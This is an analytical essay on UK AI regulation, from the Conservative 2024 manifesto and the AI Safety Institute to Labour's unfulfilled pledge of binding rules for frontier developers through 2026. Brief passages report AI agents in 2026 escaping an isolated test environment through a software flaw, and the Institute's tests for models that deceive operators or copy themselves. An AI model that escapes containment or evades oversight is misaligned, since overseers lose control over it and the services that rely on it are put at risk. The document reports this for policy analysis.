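# The UK Conservative Party's 2024 manifesto on AI safety and regulation

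## What the Conservative manifesto said about AI, and what it left out

The Conservative Party, then in government under Prime Minister Rishi Sunak, launched *The Conservative and Unionist Party Manifesto 2024* on 11 June, before the UK general election of 4 July 2024. The manifesto names artificial intelligence in six passages but does not say how the state should regulate it. It also does not mention the AI Safety Institute, which Sunak's government had set up in November 2023 to test advanced models (it became the AI Security Institute in February 2025). The term "frontier AI", meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which only a handful of companies make, is also absent.

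In government, the Conservatives did have a policy on regulating AI. *UK general election 2024* (2024), a guide to the parties' pledges by the law firm Pinsent Masons, describes it. Existing regulators used the powers they already had to oversee AI in their own fields, which is called sector-led regulation. For frontier models, the government relied on voluntary commitments, which AI companies were not legally bound to keep. The main one was to allow pre-deployment testing, in which the AI Safety Institute examines a model for dangerous abilities before its release. Labour proposed legal duties for the companies building the most powerful models, with penalties for breaking them.

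Pinsent Masons accurately described all this as the government's approach. But the description appears where a Conservative pledge would otherwise go, directly before Labour's, so a hurried reader could easily mistake it for one. The manifesto contains no pledge to keep sector-led regulation or the testing.

### The six passages

The manifesto makes its broadest statement about AI at the start of a part on innovation. It says AI will speed up human progress in this century as the steam engine and electricity did in the nineteenth, and that the UK is well placed to lead the change and is "already leading global work on AI safety". It doesn't explain the safety claim, and the next sentence is about the party's record on science. The party presumably had in mind the institute and the first international AI summit, which Sunak had hosted at Bletchley Park the previous November, but voters would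 have had to know about them already.

A few lines later, the manifesto makes its only AI pledge with a dedicated sum of money. The party would "continue investing over £1.5 billion in large-scale compute clusters", large groups of linked processors that researchers use to train and run AI models. It gave two purposes, to exploit AI's potential and to "support research into its safe and responsible use", but did not say how much would go to each. Two law firms' summaries distorted this pledge. Ropes & Gray's *UK General Election 2024 Party Manifesto Comparison* (2024) replaced "continue investing" with "invest", which makes the existing investment look new. Osborne Clarke's *What will the next UK government do about regulating and supporting AI?* (2024) described the clusters as support for AI safety research and left out the commercial and scientific purpose, which the party had put first.

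The third passage promises "doubling digital and AI expertise in the civil service". It appears in a list of measures for cutting government costs, which opens with a promise to shrink the civil service to its pre-pandemic size. Mishcon de Reya's *Key AI commitments of the major UK political parties* (2024) pointed out the tension between the two aims. They are compatible, since a smaller service can employ more specialists. However, the party gave no baseline, so nobody could have checked whether the expertise had doubled.

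Two passages concern the National Health Service. The party would use AI "to free up doctors' and nurses' time", as part of a £3.4 billion investment in health technology, and would create a "medtech pathway" to spread cost-effective medical technology, "including AI", quickly through the service. The same paragraph as the pathway also promises "nimble and agile regulation" of the life sciences, with a well-equipped MHRA, the regulator for medicines and medical devices. This is the closest the manifesto comes to sector-led regulation of AI, though the sentence is about the life sciences in general. The political scientist Jason Tucker, comparing the parties' AI pledges in *If you care about AI, this is who you should vote for* (2024), found the Conservative health plans vague compared with Labour's, which named cancer detection as a use. The Conservatives did promise technology to help clinicians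 read scans faster for 130,000 patients a year, but did not call it AI.

The last passage is about writers, musicians and other creators, whose work AI developers were using, often without permission, to train their models. The party said it would ensure that creators were "properly protected and remunerated" while also making the most of AI's opportunities. Sunak's government had tried to broker a voluntary code between developers and rights holders, but the talks failed earlier in 2024. Mishcon de Reya thought the absence of any concrete proposal "potentially telling". In *Labour, Tories Tout AI Innovation While Skirting IP Concerns* (2024), a report for the legal news service Law360, Alex Baldwin wrote that both main parties had largely ignored complaints about intellectual property. That is a little hard on the Conservatives, who at least committed to payment, though they did not say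 how it would work. Osborne Clarke found no comment on payment in Labour's manifesto.

### Laws for particular uses

Other promises involve AI without using the word. The Conservative Party said it would legislate for a new offence of creating sexualised deepfake images, which are fabricated pictures of real people. It said automated vehicles would be on British roads within the next Parliament, "thanks to our new world-leading legislation". It also promised the police new powers and tools, including facial recognition.

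The party was openly willing to legislate on AI where it could point to a specific harm, or where an industry needed a legal basis before it could operate. Even a narrow offence needs careful drafting because, as Osborne Clarke observed, a deepfake may be malicious in one setting and satirical in another. But the manifesto proposed no rules for AI models themselves that would apply whatever people use them for.

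The manifesto's general remarks on regulation, by contrast, favour less of it. "Conservatives believe in reducing the burden of regulation," the party wrote in a passage on what it saw as the freedoms of Brexit, adding that businesses had already been spared 50 million hours of administration. Tucker recommended the party to voters who wanted "more unfettered innovation" in AI. That is a fair guess about the party's instincts, but it goes too far as a reading of the manifesto. The remarks on regulation never mention AI, and in the same paragraph the party says it wants the freedom of small businesses "balanced with proportionate protections for consumers and working people".

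### Old promises, and what became of the computing money

Very little of this was new. Computer Weekly's *General election 2024* (2024) found that the manifesto mostly continued existing technology policy, and noted that the government had already made the civil service pledge and promised the NHS technology plans. The deepfake offence came from the government's Criminal Justice Bill, which, as Mishcon de Reya explained, went no further once Sunak called the election.

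UKTN's *General election* (2024) traced the manifesto's £1.5 billion compute pledge to the Autumn Statement of November 2023, when the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, added £500 million to £1 billion from an earlier budget. The UK government's *Science, Innovation and Technology backed in Chancellor's 2023 Autumn Statement* (2023) confirms the £500 million, which was to be spent over two years on the AI Research Resource, a scheme that gives researchers and small companies access to computing power. The Treasury put total planned investment at "more than £1.5 billion", according to Times Higher Education's *Autumn statement*.

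Labour won the election and shelved most of the plan within a month. BBC News' *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans* reported in August 2024 that the new government would not go ahead with £800 million for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh or £500 million for the AI Research Resource. City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* added that another £300 million for the resource was already in place and would continue. The three sums come to £1.6 billion, which matches the manifesto's "over £1.5 billion". This suggests that they are the same money and that Labour stopped about four-fifths of it.

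The new government and the Conservatives disagreed about whether the money had ever existed. The science department said the previous government had promised the £1.3 billion but never put it in the department's budget. Peter Kyle, the new science secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education reported in *Kyle* (2024). Andrew Griffith, his Conservative counterpart, replied that officials had expected the department to underspend that year. In The Independent's *Government cuts £1.3bn of UK tech and AI funding*, he also said that AI and the supercomputer had both benefited from the increase in research funding to a record £20 billion a year, which the manifesto would have raised to £22 billion.

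The two sides were partly arguing about different things. An underspend in one year does not show that anyone had set aside money for a machine that would take several years to build, and Griffith, at least as reported, did not identify a budget line. But the university had already spent £31 million on a building to house the computer, so it had clearly taken the promise as firm. The manifesto's word "continue" fits the £300 million well but is probably too strong for the rest.

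Labour later reversed its cancellation of the Edinburgh supercomputer, promising up to £750 million for it in the Spending Review of June 2025. The UK government's *Scotland to host UK's national supercomputer as Chancellor confirms £750 million investment* also mentions a further £1 billion to expand the country's AI computing power twentyfold. Computer Weekly's *UK government recommits to Edinburgh supercomputer plan with 750m funding pledge* said the news might surprise people, as it came ten months after the cancellation. Builders had started on the site by 25 June 2026, according to *UK's £750m supercomputer milestone as turf cut in Edinburgh* (2026), an announcement from EPCC, the University of Edinburgh's supercomputing centre. The machine should perform at least a billion billion calculations a second, about fifty times the capacity of the current national computer.

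Labour eventually promised more for computing than the Conservatives had, though over different years and after a delay of most of a year. It is less clear what happened to the safety half of the pledge. EPCC lists aircraft engineering, extreme weather and cancer drugs as the main uses of the Edinburgh machine, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, added the training of more powerful AI systems, but neither included research into safe AI.

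### How people read it, and what silence can show

The sharpest criticism at the time was that the manifesto was vague. Amanda Brock, chief executive of OpenUK, a body that promotes open-source technology, called it an "opportunity missed" in ITPro's *Conservative Party outlines tech sector plans in new manifesto* (2024). She credited the government with more than a year of hard work on AI and a commitment to an "elegant" approach to regulation, but complained that the party had left nearly all of this out. Computer Weekly, by contrast, wrote that the "promotion and oversight" of AI featured heavily. Brock's account is more accurate, because the manifesto covers everything from potholes to fisheries but has only six short passages on AI, none of which covers oversight.

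The law firm Mishcon de Reya expected a re-elected Conservative government to continue its existing policies. Another firm, Osborne Clarke, noted that the manifesto did not mention new AI legislation and judged this "seemingly in line" with the government's position after its 2023 white paper, which was to wait until legislation became necessary.

The manifesto does not mention the government's data protection bill, which had also lapsed when Parliament dissolved. Decision Marketing's *Tories ditch new data reforms Bill in election manifesto* concluded that the party had apparently abandoned the reform. Reading the manifesto's silence on AI regulation as continuity rests on the same assumption, that a government will probably not do what it has not promised. A lapsed bill needs a new government to bring it back, but leaving AI to existing regulators and voluntary testing needed no new law,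 so that policy could continue.

The rest of the manifesto supports the lawyers' view. The party promised bills on tobacco and vapes, on rail reform and on "backing drivers" for its first King's Speech, in which a government lists the laws it plans for the coming session of Parliament. It also promised to bring back a lapsed bill on boycotts by public bodies. It did not promise an AI bill, and very likely would have if it had firm plans for one.

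The Conservatives did not promise in their manifesto never to regulate AI by law, though they explicitly ruled out other policies. They said they would "never introduce" Labour's package of union rules and would not raise corporation tax, and they opposed state regulation of the press. Their government had said, in its response to the white paper consultation, that it might need to legislate for highly capable general-purpose models if voluntary commitments and existing regulation proved insufficient, and Osborne Clarke reported that officials had been working on AI legislation for some time. A re-elected Sunak government could have introduced such a law without breaking a manifesto promise.

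## The Conservative case for existing regulators and voluntary testing

Two government papers with the same title set out most of the policy that a re-elected Sunak government would have continued. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023) is a white paper, a formal statement of plans, which the science secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented to Parliament in March 2023. The UK government's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), published the following February, is its response to the public consultation on those plans. Between the two papers, the government hosted the Bletchley summit, founded the AI Safety Institute and considerably changed its view of the most advanced models. It considered specific action on them "premature" in the white paper, but in the response it outlined legal duties it might eventually impose on the companies that make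 them.

### Five principles for existing regulators

The white paper's main idea is that regulators should look at what people use AI for. A chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop may closely resemble one that helps diagnose patients, but the medical one can do far more damage. The government therefore refused to label whole technologies or industries as high-risk. It pointed out that even in critical infrastructure, a system that spots scratches on machinery is fairly harmless. It also decided against a new AI regulator, which it expected to clash with existing expert bodies.

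Instead, it gave the existing regulators five principles to apply:

- Safety, security and robustness: AI systems should work reliably, and the organisations responsible should keep checking them for risks.
- Appropriate transparency and explainability: people should be able to find out when and why an organisation is using AI, and to understand its decisions in as much detail as the risk warrants.
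- Fairness: systems should not discriminate unlawfully, undermine legal rights or create unfair market outcomes.
- Accountability and governance: it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage of its life.
- Contestability and redress: people should be able to challenge a harmful decision.

Each regulator would decide which principles mattered in its field, publish guidance on how they fitted the law there, and enforce that law with the powers it already had. The MHRA had started early, with a 2022 plan for AI in medical devices.

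The principles had no legal force. The government expected to add a duty on regulators to "have due regard" to them when Parliament had time, but said it would drop the idea if monitoring showed no need. The duty would have been mild, since a regulator could consider a principle and conclude that its sector required no action. Some regulators had warned that they lacked the legal basis to consider the principles. Most respondents to the consultation thought a duty would strengthen regulators' mandates, but by February 2024 the government had not introduced one and was keeping the question under review.

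Regulators working separately were likely to miss risks that fell between them, so the government began building a "central function" inside the science department. Its staff would keep a register of AI risks across the economy, monitor how well the whole system worked and look for gaps in regulators' powers, which could lead to new laws. Road safety rules, for example, rely on licensing human drivers, which doesn't work for self-driving cars, and no regulator could solve that alone. The government responded with the automated vehicles legislation that the manifesto cited as an achievement.

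In its February 2024 response, the UK government asked a number of regulators to publish their plans for AI by 30 April, covering the risks in their sectors, the skills they had and lacked, and their work for the next twelve months. It promised a steering committee by spring and a pilot service through which businesses could get advice from several regulators at once. It admitted that some regulators were "less prepared" than others and gave them £10 million to share for expertise and tools, a small sum compared with the £100 million it had already put into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

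### A hiring tool, from the applicant to the developer

Both papers use the fictional example of an AI tool that shortlists job applicants. In the 2024 version, an accountancy firm buys the tool from a British software company. The tool rejects a clearly suitable candidate, Ms Smith, who gets no satisfactory explanation and brings a discrimination claim. An investigation finds that the tool discriminates. The software company had built the tool on a foundation model, which is a large model that other businesses can adapt to many tasks. The foundation model's foreign developer had trained it on biased records of past hiring.

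Several regulators could take an interest. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, which requires organisations to handle personal data fairly, including the data in job applications. The Equality and Human Rights Commission covers discrimination under the Equality Act 2010. In the white paper's version, a recruitment company runs the tool, and the government also named the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate, which would presumably have less to do with an accountancy firm hiring its own staff. The government wanted these regulators to issue joint guidance on what to tell applicants and how to vet suppliers, detect bias and handle complaints.

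Good guidance might have led the accountancy firm to ask about bias before it bought the tool, but it would not have fixed the source of the problem, the training data chosen by the foreign developer. The developer could best correct the fault but has the least legal reason to do so. As the UK government explained in 2024, the law commonly places liability on the last business in the chain, here the accountancy firm, and only in limited circumstances on the software company above it. Equality law is particularly hard to apply to anyone beyond the business using the tool.

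The government worried that this would discourage firms from adopting AI, because they could have to pay for defects they could not find. It also saw that one flawed model might underlie products in both recruitment and healthcare, and so cause harm in sectors with different regulators. Sector-led regulation works best on businesses that deal directly with the public and is much weaker on the companies that make the underlying models.

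### What the AI Safety Institute could and could not do

The government had seen this difficulty from the start, writing in the white paper that large language models, the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, were unlikely to fall within any single regulator's remit. By February 2024 it said more bluntly that developers of the most capable general-purpose systems had the "least clear legal responsibilities", and that existing regulation covered those systems least, although they posed some of the greatest potential risks. For the time being, it relied on testing by the Institute.

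The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the Institute's founding paper, lists four areas for its early tests. Staff would test whether a model could help someone commit cybercrime, make biological or chemical weapons or spread disinformation on a large scale. They would study effects on society, such as biased or manipulative output, partly with data collected after release. They would attack a model's safeguards to see how easily the safeguards failed. They would also check whether a model had abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, including deceiving its operators, copying itself and adapting to people's attempts to intervene.

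The government promised to fund the Institute at its 2024–25 level every year for the rest of the decade, provided the Institute could show it still needed the money. It also gave the Institute priority use of the AI Research Resource, the computing scheme behind part of the manifesto's £1.5 billion pledge. The pledge was therefore more directly connected to safety testing than its wording suggested.

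The Institute had no legal power over the companies. Its founding paper describes its tests as a way to understand a model better, with no pass or fail. The Institute would not certify models as safe or take responsibility for decisions to release them. If staff found a dangerous ability, they would discuss remedies with the developer and work with the government's risk experts and regulators. Access to models also depended on the companies' goodwill. Leading companies had pledged to give the earlier taskforce "priority access", and the government said it would "seek" the same for the Institute. By February 2024, the government reported that the companies had made that pledge and that testing had begun.

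### The promises at Bletchley and Seoul

Sunak, in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies to work together on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released". The chair's statement from the session, published by the UK government as *Safety Testing* (2023), is softer. It says participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests and acknowledged that testing should take place both before and after release. Ten companies attended, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The statement does not commit any of them to handing over a particular model or set a date for doing so.

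The statement also gave governments a role in ensuring that outsiders tested models "developed within their countries". Most of the ten companies were American, so this gave Britain little say in how their models were tested, although governments planned to share results with countries where the companies would release the models. Sunak separately welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access" that the UK already had. The government does not seem to have published the terms.

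In a press release on the testing plan, the UK government described a move away from relying on companies alone to judge whether their models were safe. That describes the aim reasonably well, and getting so many rival companies to accept outside testing in principle was an achievement. But Sunak's account made the plan sound much more binding than it was.

The companies made more specific promises at the next summit, in Seoul. The UK government published *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) on 21 May, the day before Sunak called the election. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies had signed. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in a database of AI policy documents, lists China's Zhipu.ai and South Korea's Samsung as well as the large American developers.

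*Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, a summary by the law firm Freshfields, sets out what the companies agreed. Each would publish a safety framework stating the level at which it considered risks intolerable and how it would keep below that level. If it could not, it would not develop or release the model. The companies were to publish details of their thresholds before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

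Outsiders can check a company's conduct against a published threshold, which they could not do with the Bletchley statement. But each company set its own threshold and faced no legal penalty for crossing it.

### Why the government wanted to wait

Sunak gave the fullest public defence of the policy in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), delivered on 26 October, a week before the summit. He said AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely but extreme cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. But he said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

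His main reason was that AI was poorly understood. He asked how Parliament could write "laws that make sense for something we don't yet fully understand". This argument has considerable merit. The white paper noted that researchers had not agreed on how foundation models worked, what risks they posed or even what they could do. When the government later considered which models a law should cover, its best idea was to combine the computing power used in training with scores on tests of dangerous abilities. It thought this would predict a model's capabilities "reasonably well" for the time being, but that the thresholds would need regular changes. A law with a fixed computing threshold could soon miss a dangerous model that a company had trained more efficiently, while burdening harmless ones.

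In Oxford Sparks' *Expert Comment* (2023), Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute called Sunak's view "overly bleak" and said it ignored years of research into how AI works and how to reduce its main social and ethical risks. He was probably right about familiar harms such as biased hiring, but less clearly right about the unexpected abilities of new models, which even their developers could not always predict.

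A more serious weakness is that the argument from ignorance counts much less against a duty to let the state examine models than against detailed rules on how companies must build them. Parliament could have required companies to give the Institute access without first knowing what the tests would find.

Sunak's second argument was that the state had to build its own expertise before it could regulate well. At the time, the only people testing the safety of AI were "the very organisations developing it", and they were competing to build the best models quickest. He said the country should not rely on companies "marking their own homework", and repeated the point in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Some tests also require secret knowledge that only governments hold, for example about weapons.

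This is the strongest part of the Conservative case. A regulator that cannot test a model has to trust the developer's account of it, whatever the law requires. The government could also start hiring without waiting for a bill. It had about 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and more than 160 by the end of the year, across the Institute and its policy teams. But the government can gain expertise while passing a law, and the argument justifies delay only while the state is still learning.

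The third argument was economic. Sunak spoke of "a presumption to encourage" innovation and expected Britain's lead in safe AI to attract jobs and investment. In the white paper, the government added that complicated rules burden small firms most, and that the vast majority of digital technology businesses employ fewer than 50 people. It hoped that its lighter approach, which Brexit had allowed, would also attract overseas AI companies.

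The evidence for this is mixed. Sunak said that all the leading AI companies had chosen the UK for their European headquarters, which shows that they liked the country as it was, but not that a few duties on the largest developers would have driven them away. Donelan wrote that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic supported the government's approach, but these were the companies that binding rules would have covered. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak’s stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* reported that firms throughout the sector wanted clarity and oversight. The government had heard something similar, and wrote in the white paper that the lack of AI rules across sectors was creating uncertainty and could hold back innovation. Businesses may well prefer simple rules to complicated ones, but that doesn't mean they want none. The small firms the government worried about would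 have fallen outside a law aimed at a handful of frontier developers.

### When the government would have legislated

By February 2024, the government had moved towards legislation. It wrote that AI would "ultimately require legislative action in every country once understanding of risk has matured". Its press release, *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*, also mentioned the case for "targeted binding requirements" on the few companies developing the most capable systems.

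Those requirements might have included openness about training data, risk management procedures and rules on corporate governance. The government also listed, as a question for further work, when it might be necessary to pause a model's development. It recognised that voluntary promises were fragile because companies were competing intensely to release better models, their commercial interests might not match the public good, and promises would become much harder to police if more firms developed frontier models.

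Before legislating, the UK government said, it would want to establish that:

- existing safeguards were no longer adequate, and it had found targeted measures that would reduce the risks;
- it could not be sufficiently confident that all the relevant companies would carry out voluntary measures effectively;
- existing legal powers could not deal with the risks;
- binding rules would reduce the risks significantly without "unduly dampening innovation and competition".

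These are sensible questions, but the government set no date for answering them and would have judged its own answers. It had already nearly conceded the point about existing powers when it wrote that current laws and regulators might not effectively control the risks from these systems. The last condition would have been the easiest to use as a reason for delay, since almost any duty costs companies something and ministers would have decided what counted as "unduly".

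The government planned to consult experts on possible measures in the summer of 2024 and to publish an update on new responsibilities for developers by the end of the year. Osborne Clarke's report that officials had been working on legislation fits this plan. Continuing the existing policy after the election would therefore have meant continuing to prepare for binding rules.

### Whether companies were letting the Institute in

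The condition about voluntary measures soon became awkward, when Politico reported in April 2024 that several leading companies, including OpenAI and Meta, had not let the Institute test their models before release. Google DeepMind had apparently given some access. Anthropic was discussing how such testing might work, but its co-founder Jack Clark called pre-release testing a nice idea but very difficult to put into practice.

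This was the strongest objection to the policy at the time, because it judged the policy by the government's own test. If large developers were keeping the Institute out until after release, ministers had good reason to doubt that all the relevant companies would cooperate. The companies had not necessarily broken their word, because the Bletchley statement never obliged them to submit their models, even if Sunak's speech had led people to expect that they would.

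The government said in February that testing had begun and would speed up over the following months. The AI Security Institute, writing before it changed its name, said that since November 2023 it had published results for four large language models and carried out "several pre-deployment tests". So some companies cooperated, which is more than the critics expected of a voluntary scheme. But "several" does not specify which companies agreed or how long the Institute had with each model before its release, and no law required anyone to disclose this.

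## Labour's pledge of binding rules, and what became of it

Labour launched its manifesto, *Change* (2024), on 13 June 2024, two days after the Conservatives launched theirs. It promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which the Conservative manifesto had left out, and in the same sentence a ban on creating sexually explicit deepfakes. The promise of regulation was firm, but Labour did not give it much prominence. Both promises are in the chapter on economic growth. The pages on national security cover cyber-attacks and misinformation but not AI, and none of the six "first steps" at the front of the document concerns AI.

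### What Peter Kyle had proposed

Labour's manifesto does not explain what the rules would require, but Peter Kyle, the party's science spokesman before the election, had been more specific. On 4 February 2024 he told the BBC that Labour would replace the voluntary testing arrangements with a statutory code, which would require companies to release their test data and tell the government what they were testing for. Under the same plans, a company would have to notify the government before developing a system above a set level of capability, and its safety tests would need independent oversight. In the autumn of 2023, around the time of the Bletchley summit, Labour had also called for strong information security, which matters because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards, however carefully the developer tested it.

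The AI policy newsletter Transformer summarised Labour's plans on 5 July 2024, the day after the election. It reported that Kyle had also said Labour would put the AI Safety Institute on "a statutory footing" and would "legislate to require the frontier AI labs to release their safety data".

These proposals depend on one another. Advance notice gives the Institute time to prepare its tests, independent oversight stops a company from choosing only the tests its model will pass, and published data lets outside researchers check the results. A statutory footing would make the Institute harder to abolish, but Parliament could establish it in law without giving it any right to see a model. Only a separate power to demand access would fix the weakness in the Conservative scheme.

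### The case for a law

The Conservative government had accepted that competition makes companies more likely to break voluntary promises. If a rival is about to release a better model, a few weeks of government testing can set a company back, and a dangerous result could set it back much further. A legal duty applies to the rival too, so a company that waits for the tests loses less ground.

Labour's pledge would also have burdened very few businesses. In the Conservatives' example of the biased hiring tool, neither the accountancy firm nor its software supplier would have had any new duties, since neither was developing one of the most powerful models. Transformer expected the law to make the companies' Seoul promises legally binding and to require tests for dangerous capabilities. If so, a company that meant to keep its promises had little reason to worry about the law.

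There are reasonable objections to binding rules. Companies may share more with a friendly research institute than with an official body that can punish them, though this objection is weaker if they are already refusing access, as Politico reported in April 2024. A legal minimum can also become the most that any company offers. Most of the developers are American and could release their models late in Britain, or not at all. That is a good reason to keep the duties light and close to those of other countries, but a less persuasive reason to have none.

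### What the manifesto left open

Labour did not define "most powerful", and the choice of threshold could have decided whether the law applied to anyone. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. By outside estimates, several models had passed the European threshold by mid-2024, but none was publicly known to have passed the American one. Kyle had spoken instead of capability, which is more relevant than the amount of computation but much harder to measure before training, when he wanted companies to give notice.

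Labour's manifesto also did not name a regulator to enforce the rules. The Institute had the expertise, but enforcing rules could have damaged the cooperation with AI companies that its research depended on. An existing regulator would have needed to hire scarce specialists or borrow the Institute's.

Labour's manifesto also did not set out penalties. A fine that would ruin a small firm might be a minor expense for Google, and no fine can undo the release of a model that anyone can download. Most importantly, the manifesto did not say whether ministers could stop a release.

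### How much the parties really differed

Labour kept the Conservative approach of relying on existing regulators for ordinary uses of AI. It proposed a Regulatory Innovation Office to help them update their rules, speed up approvals and work together on technologies that fell under more than one regulator. This coordinating role closely resembled that of the "central function" the Conservatives were building. Both manifestos promised a deepfake offence.

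Even on frontier models, the gap between Labour and the Conservatives was narrower than their manifestos suggest. Labour promised a law for the same few companies that the Conservative government had considered regulating, but without the government's conditions. The Liberal Democrats went further than either party and proposed a regulatory framework for AI across all sectors.

### From the King's Speech to the postponements

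Transformer cited Politico reports that civil servants had begun drafting legislation for Labour, but that an AI bill was unlikely to appear in the first King's Speech. It also called it "a pretty safe bet" that companies would lobby hard to weaken any rules.

Politico was right about the King's Speech. On 17 July 2024 the King said that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for those developing the most powerful models. This was weaker than Labour's manifesto promise, because a government can seek to legislate for years without doing so. The list of about forty bills published with the speech did not include one on AI. It did include a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which at that stage had little to do with AI.

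In November 2024 Kyle still seemed to be planning a law. He said the government would legislate within the next year to make the voluntary testing agreements binding, and that the Institute would become independent of his department.

In January 2025 the government published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, which was mainly about growth. Matt Clifford, a technology investor who had helped Sunak prepare the Bletchley summit, wrote the plan and made fifty recommendations, chiefly on computing power, data and the use of AI in public services. The government backed them all. Clifford called Britain's "pro-innovation approach to regulation" a potential strength that ministers should preserve. The phrase came from the Conservatives' white paper. The plan made the AI law look like a possible threat to the government's main economic hopes for AI, though it did not cancel the law.

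Ministers then postponed the bill twice. They had planned to publish proposals by the end of 2024, but in early 2025 they delayed them until the summer. By June 2025 Kyle wanted a larger bill that would also deal with copyright, which had to wait for the next session of Parliament. There was a practical argument for combining them, because creators were pressing the government hard about AI training, but doing so tied a fairly narrow safety law to one of the most bitter disputes in technology policy. The Trump administration's hostility to AI regulation probably also made ministers more cautious.

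Kyle left the science department in September 2025, and Liz Kendall replaced him. The next parliamentary session began in May 2026 with no sign of the law Kyle had promised. Keir Starmer resigned as prime minister in June, and Andy Burnham formed a new Labour government in July.

### How a cyber security bill came to cover AI

The push for new powers came from a series of accidents in the summer of 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) did things their operators had not intended during tests and development. One used a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated test environment. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament on 7 September that existing security practices and thorough monitoring would almost certainly have prevented the incidents. He announced £115 million for two programmes, one on AI and biological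 threats and the other to prepare the government to respond to agent incidents.

He did not announce an AI bill. He said ministers would consider clarifying or strengthening protections through existing cyber security guidance and a forthcoming statutory code of practice. Three days earlier, Howse (2026) had reported for the regulatory news service MLex that ministers were also exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks.

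By 12 October the government was looking at the cyber bill itself. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) said the government would explore changes to protect hospitals, utilities and other essential services from AI systems that evade human oversight, and would look at how organisations could report near misses. "We will legislate wherever necessary," Narayan said. He also told AI companies that they should not release a system if they could not adequately control its risks, but no AI law gave him the power to enforce this advice.

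The government tabled its new clause a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the aim was to help the government understand how AI cyber security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. After consultation with industry, the details would be set out in secondary legislation, which ministers make under powers in an act.

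Smith (2026), an opponent, gave a much broader account in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, an opinion article for UnHerd. Smith wrote that ministers would have very wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and make them test their models. Companies that refused could face sanctions.

The two accounts are compatible, because a government can ask for wide powers and intend to use them narrowly. But the bill's formal title, as UK Parliament gives it, limits it to the security and resilience of network and information systems that "essential activities" rely on. AI developers would therefore come under it through their customers. In Smith's example, an energy company or data centre uses a model, or builds something on a model that anyone can download, and the bill then covers the model's developer as a critical supplier.

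This differs considerably from Labour's pledge, which singled out companies by the power of their models. The cyber bill could cover the developer of a modest model that a power station depends on. It might not cover a far more capable model that its developer is still testing and has not supplied to anyone, even though Kyle wanted the government to know about models at that stage. For the largest companies the difference may be small, since essential services are likely to use their products. Even so, the powers seem better suited to protecting those services than to deciding whether a model is safe to release.

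Smith also warned that regulation carries risks for a country that depends on American and Chinese models. She cited research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The risk is real, but the British delays happened without a frontier AI law, so they are weak evidence of what such a law would do. Her complaint about scrutiny is stronger, because the government added the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and she expected Monday 26 October to be the only real chance to examine it.

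The bill had already been in development for more than five years, according to Martin (2026) in *British government 'complacent' on cyber threats from hostile states, peers warn*, so late changes were especially awkward. The House of Lords committee whose report he covered wanted the bill to go further and regulators to have enough resources to enforce it.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to take the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The bill was therefore still not law on 5 December. Its general rules would require regulated organisations to give notice of a serious cyber incident within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72, even if the incident had not yet disrupted a service. The government would get useful information about failures only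 after they had happened.

### International agreement first

Burnham had meanwhile proposed a different route to rules for frontier AI, through the G20 group of large economies. In his first speech to the United Nations General Assembly, in September 2026, he said that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027. Koopman (2026) reported in *UK to champion global AI rulebook during G20 presidency* that Burnham wanted "a single set of global principles and standards" on transparency and safety. His model was the response to the 2008 financial crisis, when governments agreed common principles through the G20 and then implemented them at home.

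Any British law would be weaker because most leading developers are in the United States or China. They would find it harder to avoid a rule shared by all the large economies. An international agreement would also save companies from having to meet different tests in every country.

But the comparison with 2008 is optimistic. Governments then faced a crisis that was already damaging their economies, and they broadly agreed that banks needed more supervision. Hours before Burnham's speech, President Trump had rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI and said that America would "encourage it, not rein it in". The G20 works by consensus and cannot force its members to pass laws. If Britain waits for American agreement, it may wait at least until a new president takes office in January 2029, a few months before the latest date for the next British election.

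Labour's manifesto had not made its promise depend on other countries. Burnham was in effect adding a condition, much as the Conservatives had done in February 2024, but British ministers had less power to meet his.

### How much of the pledge Labour had kept

By early December 2026, twenty-nine months after the election, Labour had not kept its main promise on AI. No British law placed duties specifically on companies developing the most powerful models. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which had a Labour majority, confirmed that the UK had no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The Institute still depended on voluntary cooperation, and none of Kyle's main proposals had become law.

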